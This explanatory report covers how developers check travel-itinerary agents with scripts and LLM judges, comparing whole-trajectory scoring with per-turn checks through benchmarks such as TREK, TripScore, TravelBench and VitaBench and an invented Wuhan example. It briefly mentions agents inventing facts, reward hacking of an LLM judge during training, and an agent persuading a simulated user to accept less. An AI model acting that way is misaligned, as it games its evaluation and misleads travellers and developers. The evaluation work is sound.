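# LLM judges for travel itinerary agents: scoring the whole trajectory or checking each tool turn

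## What a travel agent produces and what can be wrong with it

A travel itinerary agent is a software system that uses a large language model (LLM) to plan a trip and write a schedule for the traveller. The model calls outside services, known as its tools, to search for trains, flights, hotels and places, and to get distances and travel times from a route planner. It can misread what a tool returns, search for the wrong thing or fill a gap with a guess, and the finished schedule may still look convincing. When there are more than a handful of trips to check, the checker is often an LLM judge, a second language model that a developer has prompted to grade another system's output or behaviour. A verifier is any checker, whether code or an LLM judge, that returns a verdict on an itinerary or a run. Some judges give one verdict on everything the agent did, while others give a separate verdict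 on each tool call and its result. The better choice depends largely on which mistakes the developer is worried about.

### From request to itinerary

*DeepTravel* (Ning, Liu et al., 2025) describes an agent that the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi has run in its business-travel app since June 2025. Its six tools cover flights, trains, hotels, places, routes within a city and general web search, and each accepts calls in a fixed format. A train search needs a departure city, an arrival city and a date, while a hotel search needs a city, a hotel name, and check-in and check-out dates. The model writes out its reasoning about the request and calls a tool, then reasons again once the tool's response has been added to its context. DiDi caps this at eight rounds. The model then writes the itinerary, which in DiDi's format lists outbound transport, hotel and return journey in that order, with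 at most two recommendations for each by default.

A turn is one such round, consisting of the agent's reasoning, a tool call and the tool's response. The trajectory is the full record of the run, from the request through every turn to the final itinerary. Trajectories can be long. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), which tests planning for several travellers at once, reports an average of 22.5 tool calls per task.

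In this literature, "turn" can also refer to the agent's conversation with the user rather than to a single tool call. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls a task "single-turn" if the agent finishes it without asking the user anything, however many tools it calls. The "turn-level" score in *Trip+* (2026) measures whether a plan, a clarifying question or an admission that no solution exists was the right kind of reply at each point in a conversation.

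Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, or trajectory, of a run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. An agent that only searches and writes makes no reservation, so the itinerary is all there is to grade. The tool responses are usually the closest thing to ground truth a verifier has.

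An itinerary is feasible if a traveller could carry it out in time and space and it meets the stated requirements. It is grounded if a tool response supports each fact in it. A plan can be impossible even if all its trains and hotels are real, or be consistent but include a train that does not exist. Both failures occur in live use. Ning and colleagues report that human annotators who reviewed DiDi's agent passed 87.63% of itineraries on feasibility and 84.42% on freedom from fabricated facts.

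### From scripts to judges

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the first benchmark in this line, gave agents six tools over a closed database of about four million records, posed 1,225 requests, and checked the finished plans with scripts. The scripts tested eight commonsense constraints (for example, every item must exist in the database, restaurants should not repeat, and the order of cities must make sense) and hard constraints from the request, such as budget and room type. The best agent that had to gather its own information, built on GPT-4-Turbo, satisfied every constraint on 0.6% of requests. *AutoRefine* (2026) has since reported 80.56% on 180 cases from the same benchmark. But scripts can only test constraints that someone can write down beforehand, and researchers soon wanted to test more. *LLMs for Human Mobility*, a survey by Gao and Wu (2026), follows this line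 through ChinaTravel, which uses vaguer requests from real people, and TripTailor, which also rates how sensible and how personal a plan is, to work in which a language model judges how well a plan fits the traveller's preferences. Cheng and colleagues took real queries from Alibaba's map service, many of which do not ask for an itinerary. They considered rule-based scoring unreliable for such a mixture, so they had an LLM judge score each run from 1 to 5 on a rubric (a written list of criteria) with three or four criteria. They kept a plain rule only for requests that the agent ought to decline.

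Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead score the 800 tasks in *TREK* by rules alone, arguing that no judge's score can certify that a plan is executable. They also point out that TravelPlanner's scores never came from code alone, since GPT-4-Turbo first had to convert each free-text plan into a structure the scripts could read. *TREK* can rely on rules because it uses a synthetic database whose prices, coordinates, facilities and routes agree by construction. Even a traveller's unstated needs can be checked against a list of facilities. A developer with live data and free-form requests has no such database, which is a large part of why LLM judges remain in use. As of July 2026, even the strongest of 15 agents, GPT-5.6, produced a fully feasible plan on only 46.2% of *TREK*'s solvable tasks, and the median agent did so on 6.6%.

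### A trip to Wuhan with four faults

The rest of this report uses a worked example. The request comes from a real user of DiDi's agent, whose case Ning and colleagues reproduce. The user wanted to travel from Suzhou to the Wuhan Conference Center on 26 June, arrive before 15:00, and stay near the river. The rest of the example is invented, including the tool responses, the itinerary and its four faults, and does not reflect how DiDi's agent handled the request. In the invented run, the agent takes four turns and recommends a first-choice hotel and an alternative.

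| Turn | Tool call | Tool response | What the itinerary states | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train search, Suzhou to Wuhan, 26 June | Direct train, arrives 14:40 | Train arrives 14:40 | A (with turn 2) |
| 2 | Route, Wuhan station to the conference centre | 45 minutes | Transfer takes 45 minutes | A (with turn 1) |
| 3 | Hotel search, first choice, 26 to 27 June | Room free, 520 yuan | Night of 26 June, 420 yuan | B |
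| 4 | Hotel search, alternative, 27 to 28 June | Room free, 480 yuan | Night of 26 June, 480 yuan | C |
| none | none | none | First-choice hotel is a ten-minute walk from the river | D |

In fault A, the train arrives at 14:40 and the transfer takes 45 minutes, so the traveller reaches the conference centre at 15:25, which is 25 minutes late. The arrival time and transfer time both match the tool responses, so this part of the plan is grounded but infeasible. In fault B, the agent searched correctly but wrote down the wrong price. In fault C, it searched for the wrong night and listed the room and price it found under 26 June, so the alternative hotel's availability on that date is unknown. In fault D, the claim about the walk to the river may be true, but no tool response supports it, and the traveller had asked for a riverside location.

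Real agents make similar mistakes. *PIVOT* (2026), a study of how agents can correct their own plans, describes an agent that listed a train at 16 yuan when the actual price was 520. On the same trip, the agent made up a 06:40 departure, although its search had returned only one train, at 16:30. On another trip, an agent accepted a return flight that landed at 21:40 when the user had asked to arrive between 14:00 and 18:00. In the most common failure in *PIVOT*, at 44–47% of cases, the agent retrieved everything it needed but did not check it against the constraints while writing the plan, which is roughly what happens in fault A.

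In early work, Xie and colleagues watched agents repeat a search with a wrong date until the agents gave up, because the database held nothing for that date. That sort of error is easy to notice. Fault C is harder to notice because the wrong date returns a plausible room. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) sorts the errors in single steps of a run into six types, two of which fit here. A search outside the requested dates would count as a constraint violation, and fault D comes close to a premature conclusion, where the agent outputs a result without having called the tool it needed.

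The four Wuhan faults are useful examples because each takes different evidence to find, but they are not a representative sample. In *GroupTravelBench*, the most common errors are missing transport between two places in the same city and journeys that start from the wrong place. Overlapping times and opening-hours conflicts are 5 to 50 times rarer.

### What the judge reads, what it is asked, how often it runs

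Whole-trajectory scoring means one verdict, or one set of scores, for the complete run. Turn-level checking means a separate verdict for each turn, on the call the agent made or on how the itinerary uses the tool's response. Both definitions describe only the judge's output. A developer also has to choose the judge's input and how many calls the judge makes, although in practice people use "trajectory-level" and "turn-level" as if the terms settled those choices too.

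A judge may read only the request and the final itinerary, or it may also read the tool calls, the tool responses and the agent's reasoning. The request and itinerary are enough to detect fault A, because the itinerary gives both the arrival time and the length of the transfer. They are also enough for a case in *TravelEval* (2026), where a plan gave a total of 2,930 yuan against a budget of 3,000 but its items summed to 5,420. To detect fault B, the judge needs the tool response containing the 520 yuan figure, because 420 yuan looks plausible on its own. Fault C requires the call itself, with its date, unless the tool repeats the date in its response. Fault D requires every turn, because the judge has to establish that none of them asked about the walk. A judge's label doesn't reliably indicate which of these it reads. The verifier that Ning and colleagues built is called trajectory-level,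 but its prompt contains the request and the agent's final answer and none of the turns in between.

The second choice is the question. With the whole Wuhan run in its prompt, a judge might have to say whether this is a good plan overall, or go through the turns one at a time, or work down a checklist. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, varied the reading matter and the question separately. The agents there handle hospital records instead of trips, and Ghafouri planted single errors in runs that were otherwise correct, then gave six judges one of four views of each run and one of three instructions (eight of the twelve combinations). The score is paired discrimination, the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their fault-free originals that it flags, so that a judge which flags everything gets zero. These are the results for errors that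 left the agent's final answer unchanged:

| What the judge read | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 |
| The same, plus tool calls | 0.46 to 0.49 |
| The same, plus tool responses | 0.81 |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.80 to 0.83 |

The narrow ranges show that the score changed little with the instruction. Nearly all of the improvement came from letting the judge see the calls and the responses. Mohammadi (2026) found a larger effect of the instruction in *trajectory-judge*. A judge that saw every step scored +0.69 when the prompt asked only about the agent's reply and +1.00 when it asked for a check of each step. The two results are probably compatible, because all three of Ghafouri's instructions direct the judge to the whole run or to its parts, whereas Mohammadi's weaker prompt directed it to the reply and away from the error. Neither study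 involved travel agents, so the sizes of these effects may differ for them. The result in the first row should still hold, because a judge cannot find an error that leaves no trace in anything it reads.

The number of calls is the remaining choice, and the one people most often mistake for the whole difference between the two methods. A single call can include every turn and ask for a verdict on each, which is still turn-level checking. Mohammadi's step-checking judge worked this way. The alternative is one call per turn, with the request, the itinerary and a single tool exchange in each prompt. The Wuhan run would then need four calls instead of one, and an average trip in *GroupTravelBench* would need more than twenty. A judge that gets one turn at a time also can't use information from the others. If the itinerary had left out the 45-minute transfer, no single prompt would contain enough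 to find fault A, because the arrival time is in turn 1 and the length of the transfer is in turn 2.

### Two questions about one turn

A developer who has an LLM judge score each turn still has to decide what it should check. The judge can check whether the agent called the right tool with the right arguments, given the request and what the agent had learned by then. Or it can check whether the itinerary correctly states what the tool returned.

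Turns 3 and 4 of the Wuhan run show why the difference matters. In turn 3 the agent searched for the right hotel on the right night but then misstated the price, so a judge that looks only at calls will pass it. In turn 4 the call has the wrong night, but the room and price in the itinerary match the response exactly. A judge that only compares responses with the itinerary will pass this turn unless the response includes the date, and it will be correct by its own criterion. The turn-level prompt that Ning and colleagues use has the judge check both the call and the report, although their main description of the verifier mentions only the comparison with tool responses.

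The two questions also require different material. To assess a call, a judge needs the request and the earlier turns, since a sensible route query has to start from the station where the train arrives. It does not need the itinerary, so this check can run while the agent is still working. The check on the report has to wait until the itinerary exists. For this check, the rubric also has to specify a verdict for responses that the itinerary never uses. For example, an agent may search for flights, find them too expensive and choose the train, leaving the flight response out of the plan.

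## Deciding which checks to give to code and which to a judge

Code can find three of the four Wuhan faults without a judge, as long as the itinerary and the tool responses are structured data. It can add the transfer time to the train's arrival time (fault A) and check the itinerary's prices and dates against the tool calls and responses (faults B and C). Code returns the same verdict every time and costs almost nothing to rerun. Fault D, the walk to the river, is harder because the claim is part of a sentence, not a field that code can look up.

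### Sorting the requirements

A developer can start by listing everything the itinerary must satisfy, including what the traveller asked for, what the tools returned and what is physically possible. Code can then check each item that a rule could decide from data the verifier will have. This nearly always includes dates, opening hours, budget sums and whether a train or hotel exists in a database. Questions of meaning and taste, such as whether a day suits a family with a toddler, go to the judge.

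Some requirements, such as "arrive before 15:00", fall in between because the comparison is simple but the value is in free text. An LLM can extract the deadline and code can then do the comparison. In *TripTailor* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an LLM extracts the places, times and activities from the itinerary itself, which is written in ordinary prose, and scripts check them against a database. An extraction error can look like the agent's mistake or hide one, so a sample of extractions is worth checking by hand.

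For the Wuhan trip, the list might look like this:

| Requirement | Checker | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| The train exists and arrives when stated | Code | Train search response |
| The traveller reaches the conference centre by 15:00 | Code, once an LLM has extracted the deadline | Arrival time, transfer time, deadline |
| The hotel's price and night are right | Code | Date in the call, price in the response |
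| The hotel is near the river | Code if the developer sets a maximum distance, otherwise a judge | Coordinates or a route response |
| The plan suits someone going to a conference | Judge | Request and itinerary |

A developer who also controls the agent's output format can move items from the judge to code. If the format had one field for the walking time to the river and another for the tool response that supplied it, fault D would show up as an empty field or a reference that doesn't match.

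### A gate, then a weighted score

*TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025, since revised with 2026 models), from the booking company Trip.com, is the most detailed published example of this division. The researchers began with a month of requests to the company's trip planner, more than 300,000 of them. Only 22.4% of users ticked the detailed list of constraints that earlier benchmarks assume, while 39.3% gave just a destination and a length of stay, and 38.3% wrote a request in their own words. The researchers therefore built one test set of 1,000 minimal requests, to which they added preferences from a fixed menu, and another of 219 free-form requests. Agents in this benchmark make no tool calls. They receive candidate flights, hotels and attractions from a frozen snapshot, so a bad search such as the one in fault C cannot occur.

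Scoring starts with a gate, a first check whose failure ends the evaluation with the lowest score. It consists entirely of rules. The format rules require a plan that code can parse, with every flight, hotel and attraction taken from the supplied data and every name and time copied correctly. The commonsense rules require complete information, activities in chronological order, visits within opening hours, and a traveller who is in the right city for each activity. Plans that pass go on to quality scoring, and the total reward is:

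R = F + C + w₃S + w₄P

F and C are the format and commonsense results. S is a weighted average of seven "soft" scores for general quality, and P is a weighted average of the preference scores. A format failure sets F to −3 and C to 0, for a total of −3. A commonsense failure sets F to 1 and C to −1, for a total of 0. A plan that passes both gets 1 for each, for a total of 2 plus its quality scores, so any feasible plan scores higher than any impossible one, however attractive.

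Consider an invented three-day plan with eight attractions that passes the gate. The traveller wanted a mid-range hotel, a moderate pace, museums and little physical effort. The soft scores use the weights that Qu and colleagues fitted:

| Soft score | How the scorer computes it | Weight | Example plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule density | Share of days with 4 to 10 hours of activity | 0.70 | 0.67 (day 1 has only 3 hours) |
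| Location clustering | 1 minus the number of long hops per attraction | 0.70 | 0.75 (two long hops) |
| Hotel consistency | Share of nights without a needless change of hotel | 0.50 | 1 |
| Daytime use | Share of days whose daytime is not left empty | 0.40 | 1 |
| Unique attractions | Penalty for repeated attractions | 0.20 | 1 |
| Attraction diversity | LLM rating from 1 to 5, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.20 | 0.75 (rating 4) |
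| Famous landmarks | LLM rating from 1 to 5, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.10 | 0.75 (rating 4) |

A hop between two consecutive stops on the same day is long if its distance is in the top 20% of all distances in the itinerary. The weighted sum of the seven scores is 2.317, and dividing by the total weight of 2.80 gives S = 0.827.

The preference scores are also proportions. Both hotel nights match the budget (1), two of the three days have the six to eight hours that count as a moderate pace (0.67), half the attractions are museums (0.5), and every day is light (1). The weights are 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.6, so the weighted average is P = 0.85. For minimal requests w₃ is 1.0 and w₄ is 0.1, so R = 1 + 1 + 0.827 + 0.085, or about 2.91. If one museum were closed at the time of the visit, the reward would be 0.

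Free-form requests use the same soft scores, but an LLM's rating out of 5 for how well the plan fulfils the request replaces the four preference scores, and w₄ rises to 1.4. If the judge gave the example plan a 3, R would be 2 + 0.827 + 1.4 × 0.6, or 3.67. A 4 would raise R to 3.95. That one-point difference in rating adds 0.28 to R, more than the 0.25 the plan would gain if its schedule density went from zero to perfect.

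### How well a quality score matches expert taste

To fit these weights, Qu and colleagues recruited 203 travel specialists, all with at least two years' experience planning trips for clients. For each of 1,468 pairs of feasible plans, three specialists independently chose the better plan or rejected both. The researchers then searched a grid of weights for the combination whose ranking most often agreed with the majority.

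The resulting score agrees with the majority on 60.29% of pairs with a clear winner, where a coin toss would get 50%. For comparison, the researchers gave LLM judges a rubric covering the same criteria. A point-wise judge scores each plan on its own, from 0 to 100, and a pair-wise judge sees both plans and picks one.

| Method | Agreement with the experts' majority, range across LLMs |
|---|---|
| Point-wise judge, ties counted as wrong | 43.19–51.64% |
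| Point-wise judge, ties left out | 54.55–62.04% |
| Pair-wise judge | 54.46–60.09% |
| Rules plus LLM ratings, fitted weights | 56.50–61.22% |

The combined score beats a pair-wise judge built on the same LLM in all four comparisons, but only by 1 to 3.4 percentage points. This is weak evidence that it is better, because the 95% confidence interval around its agreement runs from about 53% to 67%. Point-wise judges do worse mostly because of ties, where they give both plans the same score. Without ties, Claude Opus 4.6's agreement rises from 43.19% to 62.04%, which is higher than any figure for the combined score. Still, the combined score gives developers a breakdown they can inspect, and it rates each plan separately without the many comparisons that pair-wise ranking needs.

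The experts did not agree closely with each other either. Any two of them made the same choice 71.69% of the time, and all three did on 59% of pairs of plans. We can't compare these figures directly with the 60.29%, because the experts had a third option and the score is compared only with clear majorities. Qu and colleagues try to adjust for the disagreement by assuming each pair has one right answer, which every expert finds with the same probability. On that assumption, an expert is right about 83.9% of the time and the score about 68.9%, or 82.1% of the expert's rate. The adjustment is probably too generous to the score, since it treats the majority vote of three people as one person's choice. It also counts every disagreement as an error, though experts may have good reasons to prefer different plans.

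A developer therefore shouldn't rely much on a small difference in quality between two feasible plans. Averages over many trips are more reliable. When the researchers compared GPT-5.4 with four successively better-trained versions of a smaller model on minimal requests, experts preferred GPT-5.4's plan 70.1%, 54.9%, 50.4% and 47.7% of the time. GPT-5.4's plan had the higher score 72.6%, 58.7%, 51.5% and 45.9% of the time, so the experts and the score ranked the four versions in the same order.

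But even averages can depend on the judge. Shen and colleagues compared AI-written plans with real itineraries, first using two LLMs as judges and swapping the order of the plans in each pair to cancel out any preference for a position. They also used a reward model, which was trained for the study to pick the itinerary that belongs to a request over one from a similar trip. The LLMs preferred o1-mini's plan to the real one on 23.2% of requests and GPT-4o's on 12.9%. The reward model favored GPT-4o instead, preferring its plan to the real one on 22.3% of requests and o1-mini's on 12.4%. Quality is too uncertain a target for a gate, where one wrong verdict would discard a usable plan.

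### Where fixed rules stop working

Qu and colleagues also tested how removing parts of the score changes their ranking of planning systems. They measured the change with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. They averaged each system's scores only over requests where both it and a reference system had passed the gate, so the results concern quality, not feasibility.

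| Version of the score | Minimal requests | Free-form requests |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.85 | −0.07 |
| LLM ratings only | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Everything except the request-fulfilment rating | 1.00 | 0.01 |

A developer could drop the LLM ratings for minimal requests and get nearly the same ranking, but for free-form requests the rule-only ranking is unrelated to the full one. The request-fulfilment rating accounts for almost all of the difference between the two rankings, since removing any other single item leaves tau at 0.84 or higher.

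This is the best evidence available on where rules stop working, but part of the result follows from the formula. The comparison is with the full score, not directly with the experts, and on free-form requests the fulfilment rating supplies up to 1.4 of the 2.4 available quality points in that score. That weight was chosen by searching for agreement with experts, but it was also the highest value the search tried. The result does establish that general rules about pace, hotels and distances cannot replace checking what the particular traveller asked for.

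Code could still help when requests are free-form. The rules in the experiment are the same for every request, and none contains a deadline such as 15:00. The prompt for the fulfilment rating covers departure and destination, timing, transport, number of travellers and budget, along with vaguer matters such as the pace of the trip. Code could check most of the specific items once an LLM had extracted the values. The judge would then have less to decide, and an itinerary that missed a deadline could fail the gate instead of losing a point out of five. Nobody has yet measured how much of the gap this would close.

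When Qu and colleagues used the score to train an agent, they kept only the rules, because an agent can learn to exploit an LLM judge's weaknesses (reward hacking) and because rules are faster, which matters when training requires scores for a very large number of plans. The agent still improved on the full score and in the experts' comparisons. This is compatible with the −0.07, because much of the improvement came from plans that now passed the gate.

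### What has to be fixed in advance

Some benchmarks check nearly everything with code. Their designers therefore have to define in advance what exists in the benchmark's world and what form an answer takes, and anything they leave out goes ungraded.

Qi and colleagues go furthest in *TREK*, with a synthetic database and a fixed plan format. Of its 800 tasks, 267 are provably impossible. A third of these name a place that does not exist, a third require a route with no direct flight, and a third set a budget below the lowest achievable cost. An agent gets credit only if it refuses and gives the right reason, which the scorer recomputes from the database. GPT-5.6 does this on 97% of the impossible tasks. A developer with live data can't easily copy the check, because an empty search result might mean either that the hotel doesn't exist or that the agent misspelled its name.

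Rules also need testing. The *TREK* scorer flags two events on the same day if the gap between them is shorter than the minimum travel time. That minimum is the faster of a surface trip (60 km/h plus 15 minutes, and at least 45 minutes in total) and a flight (700 km/h plus three hours). An earlier version required more time for 300 km than for longer distances, so a schedule with the same gap everywhere could pass. For attraction visits, the scorer requires only 60 minutes even where the database gives a longer minimum, because the full minimum would have failed 26% of the timed visits in reference plans that people had already checked.

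Turning a traveller's unstated needs into a coded rule can leave some of them out. *TREK* lists facilities for each of 13 kinds of traveller, and a hotel usually passes if it has any one of them. For an elderly traveller the list includes lifts, grab bars and medical contacts, so a hotel with a lift passes even if its bathrooms are unsuitable. The check on whether a hotel exists compares only its name and city, so an itinerary with fault B would pass it. The scorer calculates the budget from the database price of 520 yuan and never uses the 420 yuan that the agent wrote.

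*VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses messier evidence: agents search a frozen collection of 8,210 web documents and 4,146 images, some of them outdated or contradictory. The researchers used an LLM to extract facts from the same documents into a hidden database, and people checked every entry against its source. The agent must return its itinerary as JSON, which code compares with the database cell by cell. Numbers and times must match exactly, while names only have to be similar enough in meaning. The best agent got 68.6% of its cells right on complex requests.

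The fixed format excluded 23% to 51% of attempts on those complex requests, depending on the agent, from further assessment because they produced no valid JSON. A free-text remark like the one in fault D would probably have no cell for the code to compare. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen collection also can't account for changing prices and sold-out rooms. Code checks can also be lenient, as in their budget test, which allows a plan to cost 1.5 times the stated limit.

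*Trip+* checks whether the agent gave the right kind of reply (plan, question or no solution) to each of the 570 user messages before scoring any itinerary. If the kind is wrong, the scorer records the error and skips the itinerary. This prevents a polished plan from earning credit when the agent should have asked which weekend the traveller meant. Code can run this check because the designers chose the correct kind of reply before writing each user message. With real users, nobody knows the correct kind in advance, so a judge or human annotators would have to decide.

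### Simulating the trip

A plan can satisfy every stated constraint and still send the traveller back and forth across the city. *TravelEval* tries to measure this without a judge by simulating the whole trip and computing 22 metrics in six dimensions, including accuracy, use of time and use of money. It takes road distances from a map service and starts each day at the previous night's hotel, so a badly placed hotel adds travel the next morning. It calculates queuing time by multiplying a base time for the type of attraction by factors for the date and time of day. With invented values, a museum with a 30-minute base time, a holiday factor of 1.5 and a mid-morning factor of 1.2 would have a 54-minute queue. The simulator would count that time against the plan even if the agent had not allowed for it.

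The method needs a lot of data, and some of its numbers are proxies for taste. To judge whether a day has too many attractions, *TravelEval* uses the median number per day in online travel diaries for each of four travel styles. A plan that suits a traveller with unusual preferences may therefore score poorly. The metrics also conflict. Of two baseline planners written in ordinary code, one stayed within budget on 62.73% of requests and the other on 92.17%, but the first did better on measures of the traveller's experience. Code can report both results, but someone still has to decide how to weigh staying within budget against a better experience.

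After its coded checks, *Trip+* uses LLMs to judge the traveller's experience. Four models each take the role of the traveller and rate every activity from 1 to 5 on matters such as fatigue and time pressure, and the benchmark takes the median. Across 18 agents, these scores range only from 0.48 to 0.52 on a scale of 0 to 1, while the coded feasibility scores range from 0.43 to 0.88. The judges find a fatigue problem in 97% of valid plans from the strongest agent. The plans may really be that tiring, but flagging nearly all of them doesn't help a developer choose between them. A developer who wants to use such a judge could first run it on itineraries that experienced travellers found comfortable, to see whether it flags those too.

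## Scoring the whole trajectory against a rubric

For checks that code cannot handle, a developer can have a judge score the complete run against a rubric. The developer has to write the criteria, choose a scale, decide what the judge reads, make it give evidence, and combine the results. Two systems from Chinese companies differ on nearly all of these. In TravelBench, which Cheng and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, the judge rates each run from 1 to 5 on a few broad dimensions. In VitaBench (He, Sun and colleagues, 2025), from the delivery and services company Meituan, the judge checks whether the run meets each of a set of narrow criteria.

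### Writing criteria that a judge can apply

He et al. wrote a separate rubric by hand for each of their 400 tasks, which cover deliveries, in-store services and travel bookings. Each criterion is atomic, meaning it tests one thing, such as whether a restaurant is within 500 metres. If a criterion combined the distance with a vegetarian menu, the developer couldn't tell from a "no" which half had failed. They chose rubrics because the usual alternative, comparing the final state of a database with the correct one, cannot assess a recommendation that leaves the database unchanged. For the same reason, that comparison cannot assess an itinerary agent that books nothing.

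A criterion also needs a clear boundary. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can learn a user's preferences from past conversations and purchases, and it plants wrong options among the right ones. For a user who wants a card-based game, the paper's instructions don't allow Catan as a wrong option, because Catan includes cards and a judge could reasonably accept it. Chess would be clearly wrong because it has no cards. In an itinerary rubric, "near the river" is as vague as "card-based", and "within a 15-minute walk of the river" removes most of the doubt.

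Criteria about the result don't test how the agent reached it. In one *VitaBench 2.0* task, the user wants coffee for a meeting, and an earlier conversation shows that this user can only handle low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon. The meeting is in the afternoon, but the request doesn't say so. The rubric requires that the product is coffee, is low in caffeine and goes to the user's workplace. An agent could meet all three criteria by guessing, without asking about the time. A developer who wants the agent to ask would need a separate criterion for that.

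The developer also has to decide whether the user can relax a requirement during the conversation. Chen and colleagues tell the judge to enforce the original quantities and delivery times even if the user says that fewer items or a later delivery would be fine. This makes sense in a benchmark where another LLM plays the user, because an agent might otherwise pass by persuading that LLM to accept less. The rule would be too strict for real travellers, who do change their minds.

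### Five-point ratings in TravelBench

TravelBench uses these dimensions:

| Dimension | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and planning | Whether the agent understood the goal, chose suitable tools and arguments, and avoided needless calls |
| Summarisation and extraction | Whether it used the tool responses and the conversation accurately, without inventing anything |
| Presentation | Whether the answer is clear, accurate, concise and relevant |
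| User interaction (only where the agent may question the user) | Whether it asked only for what it needed and could not find out for itself |

The judge reads the request, background such as the user's location, the list of tools, and the whole conversation with its tool calls and responses. Cheng and colleagues define every rating in words. For example, under summarisation and extraction, an invented fact is rated "very poor" and a misread field "poor". They also list which information must come from a tool or the conversation, including exact times, distances, prices and train numbers. If no tool returned a taxi fare, "about 12–15 yuan" counts against the agent, even if it looks helpful. The same rule would apply to the ten-minute walk in fault D.

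The judge has to explain each rating before giving it. An LLM writes its output in order, so its reasons can influence the rating only if they come first. Cheng and colleagues found that explaining first improved accuracy, though they don't say by how much. The output format in *VitaBench* also puts the justification before the verdict.

The ratings then go through three steps:

S = (average rating − 1) / 4

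corrected score = S × m / 5

final score = corrected score × (1 − faulty calls / all calls)

Here m is a rating from 1 to 5 by a second judge that checks the first judge's work. Suppose a run gets 4 for planning, 3 for extraction and 5 for presentation. The average is 4, so S is 0.75. If the second judge gives a 4, the score falls to 0.60. If one of the agent's eight tool calls was faulty, the final score is 0.60 × 7/8, or 0.525.

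The second judge reads the same conversation along with the first judge's ratings and reasons. It is meant to correct the score when the first judge rated a run too highly, usually by missing an invented fact. But its instructions also ask it to look for ratings that are too low, and the multiplier can never exceed 1, so a poor mark for an overly harsh evaluation would lower the run's score even further. A developer could avoid this by asking the second judge for corrected ratings instead. Using a different LLM for the second judge may also help, because both judges in TravelBench are Gemini 3 Flash and may overlook the same things.

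A call is faulty only if it breaks the tool's specification, for example by omitting a required argument or passing text for a numeric one. Fault C would therefore not lower the agent's score at this step, and the judge would have to detect it when scoring reasoning and planning.

Even this narrow penalty changes the ranking. On tasks where the agent may question the user, 15.37% of MiniMax-M2's calls were faulty, and the penalty lowers its score from 78.44 to 66.79 out of 100. On tasks without such questions, its score falls from 81.46 to 68.12, moving it from third to eleventh among 15 models. The judge rated the runs highly even though its input included all the faulty calls. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the agent partly recovered from its mistakes, and the judge's instructions allow credit for retrying after a failure. Whether this is a flaw in the judge depends on what the developer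 wants to measure. A traveller who gets a correct itinerary may not care about a few rejected calls, but the developer still pays for them.

Averaging has a more serious drawback for travel, because good ratings on other dimensions can offset a fatal mistake. A run that gets 5 for planning, 1 for extraction because it invented a train, and 5 for presentation still has an S of 0.67. The result also depends on how many dimensions the judge marks down for the same mistake. In a sample evaluation from the judge's prompt, the agent invented a flight to Xishuangbanna, and the ratings are "very poor", "very poor" and "poor", which gives an S of 0.08.

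### How closely the TravelBench judge agrees with people

To test the first judge, Cheng and colleagues had three people rate 100 runs by GPT-5.1 on all four dimensions. The judge's rating differed from an individual person's by 0.52 points on average, while a person's rating differed from the median of the three by 0.48.

These numbers are better for the judge than they may seem, because 0.48 is the lowest error that any judge could have achieved here. No single rating can be closer on average to three people's ratings than their median is. But the numbers also imply that the people often disagreed. With three raters, the average difference between two of them is always twice their average distance from the median. Ratings of 3, 4 and 5, for example, are on average 0.67 from the median and 1.33 from each other. Two people in this study therefore differed by about 0.96 points on average,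 nearly a full step on the scale.

The test would have been more informative with a simple baseline, such as a judge that gives every run a 4. GPT-5.1's average rating on tasks of this kind is about 4, so that baseline might also have had a fairly small error.

The second judge lowered the scores of 50 of the 1,500 GPT-5.1 runs (3.3%), although the published breakdown of its ratings accounts for only 39 of the 50. The researchers inspected these cases by hand and found real errors that the first judge had missed, mostly invented facts. This supports the second judge's corrections, but finding out how many errors both judges missed would require checking runs whose scores stayed the same.

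Cheng and colleagues also ran the judge three times on the same runs from four agents. The overall scores had a standard deviation of only 0.01 to 0.02 points out of 100, whereas running the agents again produced standard deviations of 0.19 to 0.81. The judge therefore adds almost no random variation, partly because a coded rule supplies a third of the overall score. But a repeatable judge can still be wrong. If it misses the date in fault C, it will probably miss it again whenever it gets the same prompt, and the incorrect score will look stable. For this reason, as the researchers point out, the comparison with people is better evidence of accuracy. They also warn that scores are only comparable if they come from the same judge model, so a developer who switches models would have to score the old runs again.

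### Yes-or-no criteria in VitaBench

In *VitaBench*, a run succeeds only if it meets every criterion in its rubric, so meeting nine out of ten earns the same score as meeting none. This works better for essential requirements than for matters of taste, because a trip that gets the traveller to a meeting late has failed even if everything else is right. A developer could require the essential criteria and average the rest, much as Qu and colleagues score a plan's quality only after it has passed a gate.

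He and colleagues tested the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by comparing its verdicts on runs by the agent GLM-4.5 with human labels. They also tried it without the criteria, and without reading long runs in overlapping sections called windows. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| What the judge had | Runs it passed | Agreement with people on whole runs | Agreement on single criteria | Kappa |
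|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and windows | 20% | 95% | 88.5% | 0.828 |
| Criteria, whole run at once | 19% | 90% | 87.6% | 0.604 |
| Windows, no criteria | 91% | 22% | n/a | 0.018 |
| Neither | 82% | 32% | n/a | 0.067 |

The written criteria made by far the largest difference. Without them, the judge passed most runs, including many that people had failed. Some of this difference may come from the information in the criteria rather than their format. A criterion can include a fact that a person worked out from the task, such as that the user eats only vegetarian food, and a judge without the rubric might never infer it.

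The researchers describe the agreement as strong, with a kappa of at least 0.81. Kappa is more useful here than the 95% agreement rate because most of the runs were failures. If the judge passed 20% of runs and agreed with people on 95%, people must have passed between 15% and 25%. A judge that failed every run without reading it would have agreed with them at least 75% of the time.

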